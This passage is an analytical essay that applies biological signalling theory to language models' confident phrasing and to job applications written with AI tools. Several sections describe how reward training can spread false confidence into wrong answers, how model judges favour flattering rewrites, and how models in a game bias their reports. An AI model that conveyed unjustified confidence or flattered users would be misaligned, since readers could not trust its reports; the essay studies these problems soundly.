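Biernaskie and colleagues describe how suitable costs could arise without punishment. They assume, as in the barn swallow example, that the best tail length for flight is longer for better males. A poor male with a good male's tail would be further from his own best length than the good male is from his, so faking is costlier for him. This holds even if honest males have tails close to their own best length.

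How much honest males exaggerate depends on how strongly the best length varies with quality. On the paper's scale, exaggeration levels off at 2 units above the best length if that length rises by 0.5 per unit of quality, and at 0.5 units above it if the length rises by 2. By the model's formula, the larger exaggeration reduces a male's fitness by about 86% and the smaller one by about 12%. A trait that was already a good cue of quality therefore needs little exaggeration to work as a signal, while a poor cue can grow into an ornament that greatly reduces fitness.

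An index in the strict sense, such as the tiger's scratch marks, needs no punishment to keep it honest either. Most supposed indices are less secure. The depth of a red deer's roar depends on the length of its neck, which tends to go with body size, and larger deer tend to be better fighters. Chisausky and colleagues note that a stag could in principle grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. The longer neck would probably do the stag more harm than good, but then the roar is honest because faking it is disadvantageous, not because faking it is impossible. In their view, a signal is unfakable only when it displays the relevant quality directly. A dance that requires great agility is an index of agility, but not of skill at finding food, even if agile birds usually find more.

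Számadó and colleagues add in *A general signalling theory* that a physical constraint does not fully explain why a signal is honest. Researchers can rarely tell whether an animal is unable to fake the signal or could fake it but would be worse off. If it is unable, they still have to explain why selection has not loosened the constraint.

### Shared interests

A free signal can stay honest even when interests only partly overlap, as in John Maynard Smith's *Sir Philip Sidney game*. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version in which a chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. Its parent has some food, which it can give to the chick or keep. Because they are relatives, each counts part of the other's gains and losses as its own.

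Suppose a parent and chick each give the other's gains and losses half the weight of their own. The food is worth 0.8 to a needy chick and 0.1 to a healthy one, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it away. The parent wants to feed a needy chick, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.3, but not a healthy one. A healthy chick that took the food would gain 0.1 but lose half of the parent's 0.3, or 0.15. It does better by staying silent, so free begging is honest.

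If the food is worth 0.3 to a healthy chick, the chick's interests conflict with the parent's. The chick would now gain 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 by being fed, while the parent would still rather keep the food. Begging separates the two kinds of chick completely only if it costs at least 0.15, and a needy chick has to bear that cost.

Signals that convey less information can be both free and honest. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that free honest signals are possible in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions, and that they leave both parties better off than the costly signals studied in earlier papers. In these equilibria, signallers in somewhat different states can send the same signal, so the receiver learns only roughly how needy a signaller is.

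Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, used thousands of random games to measure how much shared interest matters to communication. In each game, the sender knew which of three states the world was in and sent one of three free messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. The researchers drew both players' payoffs at random and measured how similarly the two ranked the actions in each state. The more similar the rankings, the larger the share of games with at least one equilibrium in which the messages were informative and the receiver acted on them.

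A few games had such an equilibrium even though the players ranked the actions in exactly opposite orders. In one constructed example, the action that both players rank second in a certain state gives each of them 5, while each alternative gives 6 to one player and 0 to the other. The messages convey 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information. The equilibrium is fragile, because the receiver could start ignoring the messages without losing anything.

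### Signals that are honest some of the time

When a signal costs something, but too little to stop all deception, a population can settle into a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which some signallers are honest and others always send the signal, while some receivers respond to it and others never do. In the conflict between parent and chick, for example, suppose half the chicks are needy, the food is worth 0.3 to a healthy chick, and begging costs 0.05. If every parent fed every begging chick, all healthy chicks would beg. Parents would then do better to feed none, and begging would gain the chicks nothing.

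The population is in equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. When two thirds of healthy chicks beg, 60% of begging chicks are needy. Food given to a begging chick is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average, and half of that equals the parent's loss, so parents do equally well whether or not they feed it. Healthy chicks do equally well whether or not they beg when parents feed one begging chick in three, because a third of 0.15 equals the cost of begging.

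When a chick begs, the probability that it is needy rises from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A silent chick is certainly healthy. If the cost of begging fell, parents would feed begging chicks less often at equilibrium, and healthy chicks would beg no more often than before. At a cost of 0.015, parents would feed one begging chick in ten.

Kane and Zollman used simulations to test how often evolution leads to this outcome. They generated 1,000 random games in which costly, fully honest signalling was stable and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of these games, very few starting populations evolved full honesty. The hybrid equilibrium evolved considerably more often, both in a corresponding set of games with less costly signals and in games where chicks could choose between a high-cost and a low-cost signal. When the cost was close to zero, however, parents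 hardly responded and communication seldom started. The simulations show that partial honesty can evolve more easily than full honesty, but not how common it is in nature, because the randomly generated games do not represent any real species.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel used a game to work out how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's game and uses it to test language models as senders.

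A consultant, for instance, might know what share ω of a budget a project needs, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The client wants to spend ω, and the consultant wants the client to spend ω + *b*, where *b* is the consultant's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual spending and their own ideal. The consultant cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the client believed the report, the consultant would have a reason to add *b* to it, and if the client subtracted *b* to correct for this, the consultant would have a reason to add 2*b*.

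The consultant can still report which of several intervals contains ω. The client responds by spending the midpoint of that interval, which is the best guess. For this to be stable, a consultant whose ω lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two reports. The consultant's ideal, ω + *b*, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this means that

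*t*₁ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2],

which rearranges to

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.12, the difference is 0.48. If there are two intervals and the lower has length ℓ, then ℓ + (ℓ + 0.48) = 1, which gives lengths of 0.26 and 0.74. Three intervals would need 3ℓ + 1.44 = 1, so ℓ would have to be negative. The consultant can credibly convey only whether the project needs less or more than 26% of the budget.

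The client spends 13% after a low report and 63% after a high one. A consultant who knows that the project needs 20% would like the client to spend 32%. After a low report the client spends 19 points less than that, and after a high one 31 points more, so the consultant reports truthfully. The message is free and no one punishes a lie, but a false report would still leave the consultant worse off because the client would overreact. The low report is also more precise, since it goes against the consultant's bias.

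In general, N intervals are possible if 2*b*N(N − 1) is less than 1. The consultant can therefore use up to seven intervals with a bias of 0.01, four with 0.04 and three with 0.08, and can convey nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. With any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the client ignores every message and the consultant has no reason to make them informative.

### The dispute over the handicap principle

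Biologists who accept these results still disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea to keep, and two of the three people who wrote the 2001 paper are now on opposite sides. Számadó, writing with Zachar and Penn, wants biologists to reject the handicap idea entirely. Bergstrom, writing with Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, rejects the *handicap principle*, the claim that handicaps explain honest signals in general, but defends the *handicap hypothesis*, which applies to particular signals.

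Számadó and colleagues argue in *A general signalling theory* that a cost to honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. They want biologists to speak of trade-offs instead of costs. A trade-off links two quantities that cannot both increase, such as survival and mating success. In their theory, a signal is honest when good and poor signallers face different trade-offs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research published a summary for general readers, *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, in which Zachar says the real question is what a signaller would have to give up to fake the signal.

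Chisausky and colleagues worry that such criticism will lead people outside the field to think the handicap hypothesis is illogical. If a signal costs more for those who would use it to mislead, and its cost rises gradually, then honest signallers can bear a high cost and the signal will still be reliable. Some species may signal this way. Signals can then range from free to costly, and where a species falls in that range depends on the shape of the cost function. Chisausky and colleagues think only research on real animals can show which arrangements are common.

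Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Chisausky and colleagues define the handicap hypothesis to include differences in cost between signallers. Számadó and colleagues define it as the claim that signals must be costly or wasteful to be honest, and they count differences in cost as a trade-off. Both groups therefore accept the logic of Grafen's model but disagree about whether to call its signals handicaps. Biernaskie and colleagues keep the name "costly signalling theory" but explain honesty throughout by the cost of faking.

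The two groups also interpret the evidence differently. Számadó and colleagues think the failure to find large costs in peacocks, nestlings and other animals is enough to reject the handicap hypothesis. This conclusion is hard to justify for signals in general, because a model that allows costs of any size at equilibrium also allows high ones.

They also differ over whether honest signalling requires better signallers to be more efficient. Számadó and colleagues write that high-quality signallers enjoy a better "exchange rate" between what they invest and the fitness they gain. Chisausky and colleagues give a counterexample that could describe a hungry chick, which benefits greatly from food but tires quickly when it begs. By their formulas, the hungry chick begs about twice as much as the well-fed one and gets about 1.1 units of benefit per unit of cost, compared with 3.8 for the well-fed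 chick. Begging is still honest because, at the level where the well-fed chick stops, a little more begging still brings the hungry chick more benefit than cost. The example refutes the claim about efficiency if the claim is about total benefits and costs, but not if it is about the effect of a small increase in signalling.

Both sides agree that honest signallers need not pay anything, and that the losses a cheat would suffer keep a signal honest.

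## The theoretical argument applied to language models

Whether "I'm fairly confident" can be an honest signal depends largely on who loses something when an answer with that phrase is wrong. The signaller could be the individual answer, the model during training, or the company that develops the model.

Producing a single answer takes the same computing time whether the answer is right or wrong. Animals can also be penalised later for a false signal. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore or ostracise individuals whose signals are often unreliable. A single answer involves no later interactions in which it could be penalised. That leaves only the computing time, which cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, just as schooling cannot distinguish more able workers from less able ones if it costs them all the same.

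### What a model can lose in training

During training, a model can lose reward. Suppose raters add 1 point for a confident tone and subtract 5 when they notice that a confident answer is wrong. As with other false claims, the penalty discourages false confidence only if raters catch it often enough, which here means noticing more than one in five confident wrong answers. The 5 points must also be in addition to whatever a hedged wrong answer loses. If raters subtract 5 points for every error, whatever its tone, they reward accuracy but do not discourage false confidence.

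*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a system that reports how likely it is to be right. The system receives a score for accuracy, which is highest on average when the report is truthful, and it also benefits if the report wins approval. Under one common scoring rule, a misreport lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the system's true estimate. Suppose a supervisor wants to approve only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right, and approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. If the supervisor approves every report of 70% or more, a system whose true estimate is 55% loses only 0.0225 by reporting 70%, so it exaggerates and wins approval, as it would with any estimate between 50% and 70%.

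The supervisor can correct for this by raising the approval threshold to 90%. A system with an estimate of 70% would lose exactly 0.04, the value of approval, by reporting 90%, and a system with a lower estimate would lose more. Systems with estimates between 70% and 90% all report 90%, so their reports are inflated but still sort the answers as the supervisor wants. This works only if accuracy counts for enough relative to approval. If approval were worth more than 0.09, some systems with estimates below 70% would gain by reporting 100%, and no threshold would exclude them. Lovén and Tarkoma prove the general result for every scoring rule that makes the truthful report uniquely best.

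### What a developer can lose

A developer can lose customers, its reputation or a lawsuit. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a group of people if the group can question it about its actions, discuss the answers with it and impose sanctions. Kun thinks today's AI too often fails this test. A company can pass more easily because it has staff who can answer questions and money that a court can take. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but is not a speaker who takes responsibility. Someone else may take that responsibility, since according to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), some of a model's outputs may serve as assertions by proxy for people who authorise or adopt them, even if the model itself cannot assert anything.

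The developer's losses affect the wording of answers only indirectly, because the company does not write each one itself. A complaint about false confidence changes later answers only if the company changes the model's training or instructions. Customers can also punish the developer only for errors they discover. A traveller turned back at the border will know that the passport advice was wrong, but someone misinformed about a medieval battle may never find out.

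Customers may even reward the wrong style. Kubsch cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more, although short conversations with it made them more extreme and more certain in their views. So a developer that competes for users could lose more by making its model less agreeable than by leaving some errors uncorrected.

### Selection without intention

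Biological signalling models, including Grafen's, require a process that makes a variant more common when it brings a higher payoff, and reinforcement learning is such a process. The models do not require signallers to have intentions. This answers the objection that signalling theory deals with conflicting interests and a language model has no interests. Maynard, too, describes chatbots as having no stake in a conversation.

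For some simple learning rules the correspondence is exact. Biologists describe selection among competing variants with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a variant's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

In biology, the share is the fraction of a population that has the variant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, matches this fraction to the probability that a learning system takes an action, and calls them "the same number in both readings". It cites Börgers and Sarin's 1997 theorem about a learning rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoff it has just brought. As the learning steps become very small, the rule follows the replicator equation over any fixed period.

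Suppose 20% of a model's wrong answers contain the phrase "I'm fairly confident", and that wrong answers score 0.7 points with the phrase and 0.5 without it. The average score is 0.54, so the phrase's share initially grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.54) = 0.032. It keeps growing, without any intent to mislead, until nearly every wrong answer contains the phrase.

The algorithms that train large language models are more complicated than this rule, and one adjustment can change the wording of many kinds of answers. The receivers also differ from those in Grafen's model, where females who misread a display lose fitness, so selection improves their reading. A paid rater usually loses nothing by missing a confident error, and developers often keep the reward model fixed while using it to train the language model. Training can then push the wording towards whatever the reward model scores highly,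 without receivers adjusting as they do in the biological models.

Selection during training is also different from strategy within a conversation. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a bias in the Crawford–Sobel game, the models by default reported the true state plus their bias, rather than something vague. A consultant who did this would report that a project needs 32% of the budget when it needs 20%, and a client who knew the habit could subtract the 12 points. Some models could work out the vague equilibrium reports when told how many intervals to use, but this usually left them worse off. The researchers point out that the experiment does not show what the models would do where vague reports would benefit them. It also does not show which habits a model would learn if training rewarded biased reports.

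### Why wording match does not separate good answers from bad

A reliable model and an unreliable one can repeat "about to run out" at the same small cost *c*. If users or raters like the borrowed phrase, both models gain the same approval *g*. Repeating it therefore benefits both models if *g* is greater than *c* and neither if *g* is smaller. The same holds for the right and wrong answers of a single model. The result is a pooling equilibrium, in which the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1.

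Chisausky and colleagues list the ways in which a signal can stay honest, and wording match does not fit any of them well. Its cost does not depend on accuracy. Its benefit could depend on accuracy, as the benefit of food depends on a chick's hunger, but only if raters knew which answers were right and gave more credit for borrowed phrases in those answers. Wording match is not an index of accuracy either, because a model can copy the user's words without any information about border rules. If the user and developer had the same interests, there would be no reason to mislead, but this alone would not connect a borrowed phrase with a correct rule.

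A match between the wording of the answer and the question could still be a cue. A model that misread a question about a passport as one about visas would be less likely to repeat the user's words. A match would therefore be evidence that the answer was on the right subject, and so weak evidence that it was correct. Any value the cue had would come from how models process text, since neither signalling cost nor approval would maintain it.

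The argument also assumes that borrowed wording wins approval, but whether it does depends on the judge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they agreed excessively with the user. One rewrite, about the benefits of exercise, praised the user's "insightful question". Three commercial models acting as judges preferred such rewrites about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. The rewrites mixed flattery with agreement, so the experiment did not measure the effect of borrowed wording alone. But a developer that replaces human raters with a model may reward a style that people do not favour.

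Training need not make repetition more common if the reward does not favour it. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested a method that rewards an answer when a second model can infer from it what the user had asked. The share of answers that reproduced the whole prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3% during training, even though such a reward might be expected to encourage repetition. The paper's explanation is that copying did not directly raise the reward, because the second model treated a repeated prompt as more text to summarise.

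A computer-checked proof is different because its reliability does not depend on approval. The writer states a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. If the checker is sound, a false theorem cannot pass, however much effort the writer makes. Comments such as "clearly" or "I hope this is right" do not affect the result.

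A proof supports only the statement that the program has checked. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* notes that a system may be able to certify its own computation and still lack grounds for the claim it presents to the public. For example, a program could prove that a passport with four months of validity left meets a three-month requirement on a certain date, but it could not prove from the calendar that Italy has such a requirement.

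### Maynard's honest non-signals

If a style carries no information, readers should learn to ignore it, but Maynard offers a reason why they may not. The argument starts from *epistemic vigilance*, a term that Sperber and colleagues introduced in 2010 for the mental processes by which people check what others tell them. In Maynard's account, these processes run alongside comprehension and monitor a message for reasons to doubt it. Hesitation, an obvious motive, a poor record or a conflict with what the reader already knows can raise doubt. If nothing does, the reader provisionally accepts the message. A fluent, warm answer from a chatbot gives little cause for doubt, and because the fluency is real, the reader has no pretence to detect.

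Hidden effort is only one reason readers may not discount such an answer as they would an advertising slogan. Unlike an advertiser, who obviously wants to sell something, a chatbot earns no commission, although Maynard allows that the company behind it may have its own interests. The answer also fits the user's question, while a slogan is the same for everyone. Wording match is one way an answer can fit the question.

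Kubsch uses a similar argument to answer the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who holds that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch agrees about human speakers, because they have a reputation to lose, but does not extend the conclusion to chatbots.

Maynard's argument relies too heavily on the cost of production. Signals can be honest without being costly, so the low cost of fluent text does not prove that fluency is uninformative. Maynard's observation that a model presents false information with the same grammatical polish as true information is better evidence. It implies that polish has a likelihood ratio of 1. That could be true of grammar but not of hedges, so researchers have to test separately whether each feature is informative.

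Maynard presents the idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The largest study the paper cites, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 models and found that AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. The study measured short-term attitude changes on particular topics, and such changes do not show that vigilance failed. Maynard adds that bypassing vigilance is not always harmful, for example when someone without access to a doctor receives accurate medical information.

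The effect should also be weaker when readers are more vigilant. Maynard expects more vigilance from people who have been warned about the system, are deliberating over an important decision, know the subject well, compare several sources or have repeatedly seen the system make mistakes. People learn much of their vigilance, so they may eventually discount a chatbot's fluency as they discount slogans. Kubsch cites work by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unjustified, and then preferred the source whose confidence matched its accuracy. Readers who never discover a chatbot's errors don't get this chance to adjust their trust.

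### Whether models have a counterpart to uncertainty

Maynard also argues that language models "do not experience uncertainty and thus do not naturally signal it". The second claim does not follow from the first. A wasp's facial spots can indicate its fighting ability whether or not the wasp experiences anything. A hedge is informative only if some state of the model differs between right and wrong answers and affects the wording.

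Maynard's own description of how models work includes a possible sign of reliability, the probabilities that a model computes for the next token. After "your passport must stay valid for another", it might give "three" a probability of 95%, or it might give "three" 50% and "six" 45%. In the second case, a user who asked the question several times would probably get conflicting answers and could take that as a warning. A single answer would not reveal the difference, because the system might pick "three" in both cases and continue just as fluently.

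These probabilities are an imperfect measure of uncertainty about facts. A model may divide its probability between two ways of saying the same thing, or give a high probability to a rule that has since changed. Maynard is therefore right that written answers do not show uncertainty automatically, the way hesitation often does in speech. But a model could base its hedges on these probabilities, and only experiments on models' internal states can show how far the wording follows them.

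### How a rewarded cue loses its value

A hedge could carry some information before anyone rewards or punishes it. People write "I think" more often when they are unsure, and a model trained to imitate them may use the phrase more often on subjects where people disagree or know little. If the model also makes more mistakes on those subjects, its hedges are a cue to its accuracy.

Training can reward unexpected stylistic cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched data that developers use to train or test reward models, in which some answers are marked as preferred and others as rejected. Of the maths answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", 86% were preferred. The odds that an answer was preferred were about 23 times as high with the phrase as without it. The phrase does not make a calculation correct, but a model that wrote many of the better answers may simply have used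 it often. A reward model that learned this pattern would reward the phrase in wrong answers too.

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) restates the law for signals: if a signal can earn a reward separately from its content, pursuing the reward erodes the signal's meaning.

The replicator equation shows how this could happen to a confident tone. The model in the earlier example answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and uses the tone in 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the tone earns the same extra reward whether the answer is correct or wrong, the equation multiplies the odds of using it by the same factor in both cases.

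| Odds of the tone multiplied by | Tone in correct answers | Tone in wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a correct answer, tone present | Answers without the tone | Chance of a correct answer, tone absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the reward) | 90% | 30% | 3 | 92% | 220 | 36% |
| 4 | 97% | 63% | 1.5 | 86% | 95 | 23% |
| 16 | 99% | 87% | 1.1 | 82% | 31 | 18% |

The model's accuracy does not change, but the tone's likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.1 because the tone was already common in correct answers and spread mainly among wrong ones. The absence of the tone becomes a stronger sign of error, but only 31 answers now lack the tone, down from 220, and most wrong answers have it.

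In Biernaskie and colleagues' model, a cue does not lose its value in this way when it becomes a signal, because better males can exaggerate the trait and poor males cannot easily copy them. A language model could also move from "fairly confident" to "certain", but it could do so just as easily in a wrong answer. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This limits how far the odds of a confident tone rise, but does not reduce the reward for that tone in wrong answers relative to right ones.

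Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe the same problem from the receiver's side. In their model, a bank or a search engine, for example, sees

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + *m* × weight × gaming ability,

where *m* measures how easy the behaviour is to manipulate and the weight is how strongly the decision depends on it. Only natural behaviour matters to the decision-maker. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could subtract the exaggeration, as the client could with the consultant's constant bias. When gaming ability varies, a high score may come from good natural behaviour or from skilful gaming, and a greater weight makes the two harder to tell apart.

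Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with example weights. Before anyone games the measure, the best weight might be 1. If the decision-maker keeps revising it as people respond, it might settle at 0.7. A decision-maker who could commit to a rule in advance would do better with a lower weight, perhaps 0.6, even though 0.75 would seem best given the resulting data. By analogy, a developer could keep a stylistic feature more informative by giving it less weight in the reward than its current correlation with good answers would justify.

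### When a free stylistic feature could be honest

A feature that costs nothing to produce could still be informative under several conditions, each of which leads to a testable prediction.

1. Something in the model must differ between right and wrong answers. A measurement that ignores style, such as how often repeated runs agree, should then predict accuracy. If no property of the model's processing predicts accuracy, its phrasing cannot do so either.

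2. The wording must depend on that difference. Among questions of similar difficulty, a single model should use confident phrases more often when it is right and hedges more often when it is wrong.

3. If the feature earns approval, false use must cost more reward than it gains. Suppose developers train one copy of a model on approval alone and another with an added penalty for confident errors. The second copy's confident tone should have the higher likelihood ratio, unless the graders catch too few errors for the penalty to outweigh the approval.

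4. Without such a penalty, a feature can remain a useful cue only if it earns no reward of its own. Its likelihood ratio should move towards 1 as preference training proceeds, and the change should be greatest for the features that raters like most.

5. If developers' losses keep a style honest, it should be more informative where customers soon discover errors. A confident tone should then say more about computer code, which may fail as soon as someone runs it, than about obscure historical facts.

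6. Readers must be able to adjust. People who learn which answers were wrong should gradually stop relying on uninformative features, while people who receive no such feedback should continue to rely on them.

The pooling argument predicts that borrowed phrases are equally common in right and wrong answers, once researchers account for whether the model understood the question. A clear difference would mean that the argument is missing a cost, a benefit or a cue.

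## Tests with people: laboratory games and labour markets

Researchers who study animals can rarely change the cost of an honest signal without also changing the cost of a false one. Experimenters can set the two costs separately in a laboratory game. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) did this in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, with 196 students in Budapest who played for money.

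In each round, a computer made half the students signallers and the other half receivers. It gave each signaller a high or low quality that only the signaller knew. The signaller sent one of two meaningless symbols, and the receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. A signaller of either quality earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource. A receiver earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. After each round, the students learned the signaller's quality. Each treatment lasted 20 rounds, with new roles and partners in every round.

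The researchers varied what high-quality signallers paid for one of the symbols, the "high" signal. It cost them 100 forints, cost nothing or earned them 100. They also varied how much more the high signal cost than the low one. The extra cost was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality signallers and 200 for high-quality ones. In the last case, winning the resource with the high signal left a low-quality signaller 300 worse off than sending the low signal and getting nothing, but it left a high-quality signaller 1,000 better off.

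The price by itself made little difference. Signals matched quality 60% of the time when the high signal cost high-quality signallers money, 57% when it was free and 59% when it paid them, a spread that chance could easily produce. The extra cost mattered much more. (Guessing would give about 50% in every column.)

| Extra cost of the high signal | Signals that matched quality | Receivers who acted on the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
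|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everyone | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance only when the extra cost differed between the two types. By the last rounds of those games, about 65% of high-quality signallers sent the high signal and more than 90% of low-quality signallers sent the low one, which gave the high signal a likelihood ratio of at least 6.5. Receivers made poor use of the signal, though. If they had always acted on it, 71% of their decisions over the whole game would have been correct.

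The experiment is good evidence that an honest signal does not have to cost its sender anything. It tests Zahavi's idea less well, because the price was small compared with the prize and because Zahavi also assumed that strong males bear a burden more easily than weak ones.

Some students were more honest than their pay-offs gave them reason to be. When the high signal cost everyone an extra 1,500, nobody could profit from it, yet high-quality signallers still sent it more often than low-quality ones. Számadó and colleagues suggest that students who kept changing roles had a reason to make the signals useful, or that some people prefer to tell the truth. Either motive could also make human signals outside the laboratory more honest than their costs alone would make them.

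### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs with a price and a brief written proposal. Language models sharply reduced the effort needed to write a proposal, and that effort had helped employers choose between applicants. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

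To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. They counted the first five double, but set them to zero if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. Scores run from 0 to 18. They scored all the proposals from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a large sample of the later ones.

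Even before ChatGPT, tailoring an application took little effort, but enough to make the application informative. Workers took an average of a minute and a half to read a job post and apply. The same worker's applications scored higher for tailoring when they took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal at one click. Employers were not told when applicants used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average for all proposals. Among these proposals, scores tended to be lower when applicants spent longer on the application.

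| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | About zero |

The proposals' scores varied more than before but no longer predicted who would do the job well. The later sample of completed jobs is smaller (1,659 against 8,185), but it is large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Employers still favoured tailored proposals to some extent, perhaps because some had not adjusted to the change or because they valued something that the ratings miss.

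Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information. They fitted a version of Spence's model to the market before ChatGPT, then simulated that market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were about as well off as before because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

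These figures depend on the model, which estimates a worker's ability from their price and the time they spent applying, assuming that effort is easier for able workers. The simulation therefore estimates how much sorting the market would lose if Spence's explanation is right, but does not test that explanation. It also removes the signal completely, whereas in the real market it only weakened.

### What employers used instead

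In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site over eight months of 2023. Their measure of tailoring is close to wording match. It counts the words that a cover letter shares with the job post and gives rarer words more weight, so repeating "horizontal scrolling" raises the score more than repeating "website".

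Before the writing tool was introduced, a letter one standard deviation closer to the job post was 17% more likely to win the job. A phrase borrowed from the post could be informative because a worker normally had to read the post to borrow it. The tool can copy the phrase for a worker who hasn't read the post. Workers sent over three quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of the click.

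Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare them with workers who could not. Using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained most from access to it. This narrowed the gap between workers, which matters more for the theory than the drop in effort itself. If tailoring had only become easier for everyone, able workers could in principle have stood out by doing more of it, as with schooling in Spence's model, although a letter can't be more than fully tailored.

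After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who still read the post and wrote the letter themselves also got less credit for doing so.

When choosing whom to contact, employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the site. Overall hiring rates, job completion rates and wages did not change noticeably. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that work histories partly replaced the lost information. But in Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, which gives reason to doubt that interpretation.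 Hiring rates can stay the same while the workers hired are weaker. Relying on past work also makes it harder for good newcomers to get a first job.

The evidence about employers is less secure than the evidence about workers. Every employer saw letters from the same changed pool, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the tool. The timing and pattern still suggest that employers were reacting to the new letters. The change appeared in the first month, and employers who had hired on the site before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with about 29% among employers who hadn't hired there before.

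Galdin suggests in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that employers could use live tests, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Both would show the worker's skill directly, so they are closer than a letter is to being an index.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Complex prose in a scientific paper used to accompany other signs of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined whether this still holds for preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used statistical traces in the text to identify papers written with a language model, measured the complexity of the abstracts, and treated later publication in a peer-reviewed journal as a sign of quality. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a journal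 if they were written without a model, but less likely if they were written with one.

If complex prose had merely become uninformative, the second group would show no relationship. Bietti and Bangerter (2026) argue in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing undermine…* that models change what a scientific text signals by making it easier to produce. The reduced effort can explain why the old relationship disappeared, but not why it reversed. Perhaps authors with weak results let the model rewrite more of the paper, or authors who leave its ornate sentences unedited are also less careful with their research. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, since reviewers may react to the prose itself.

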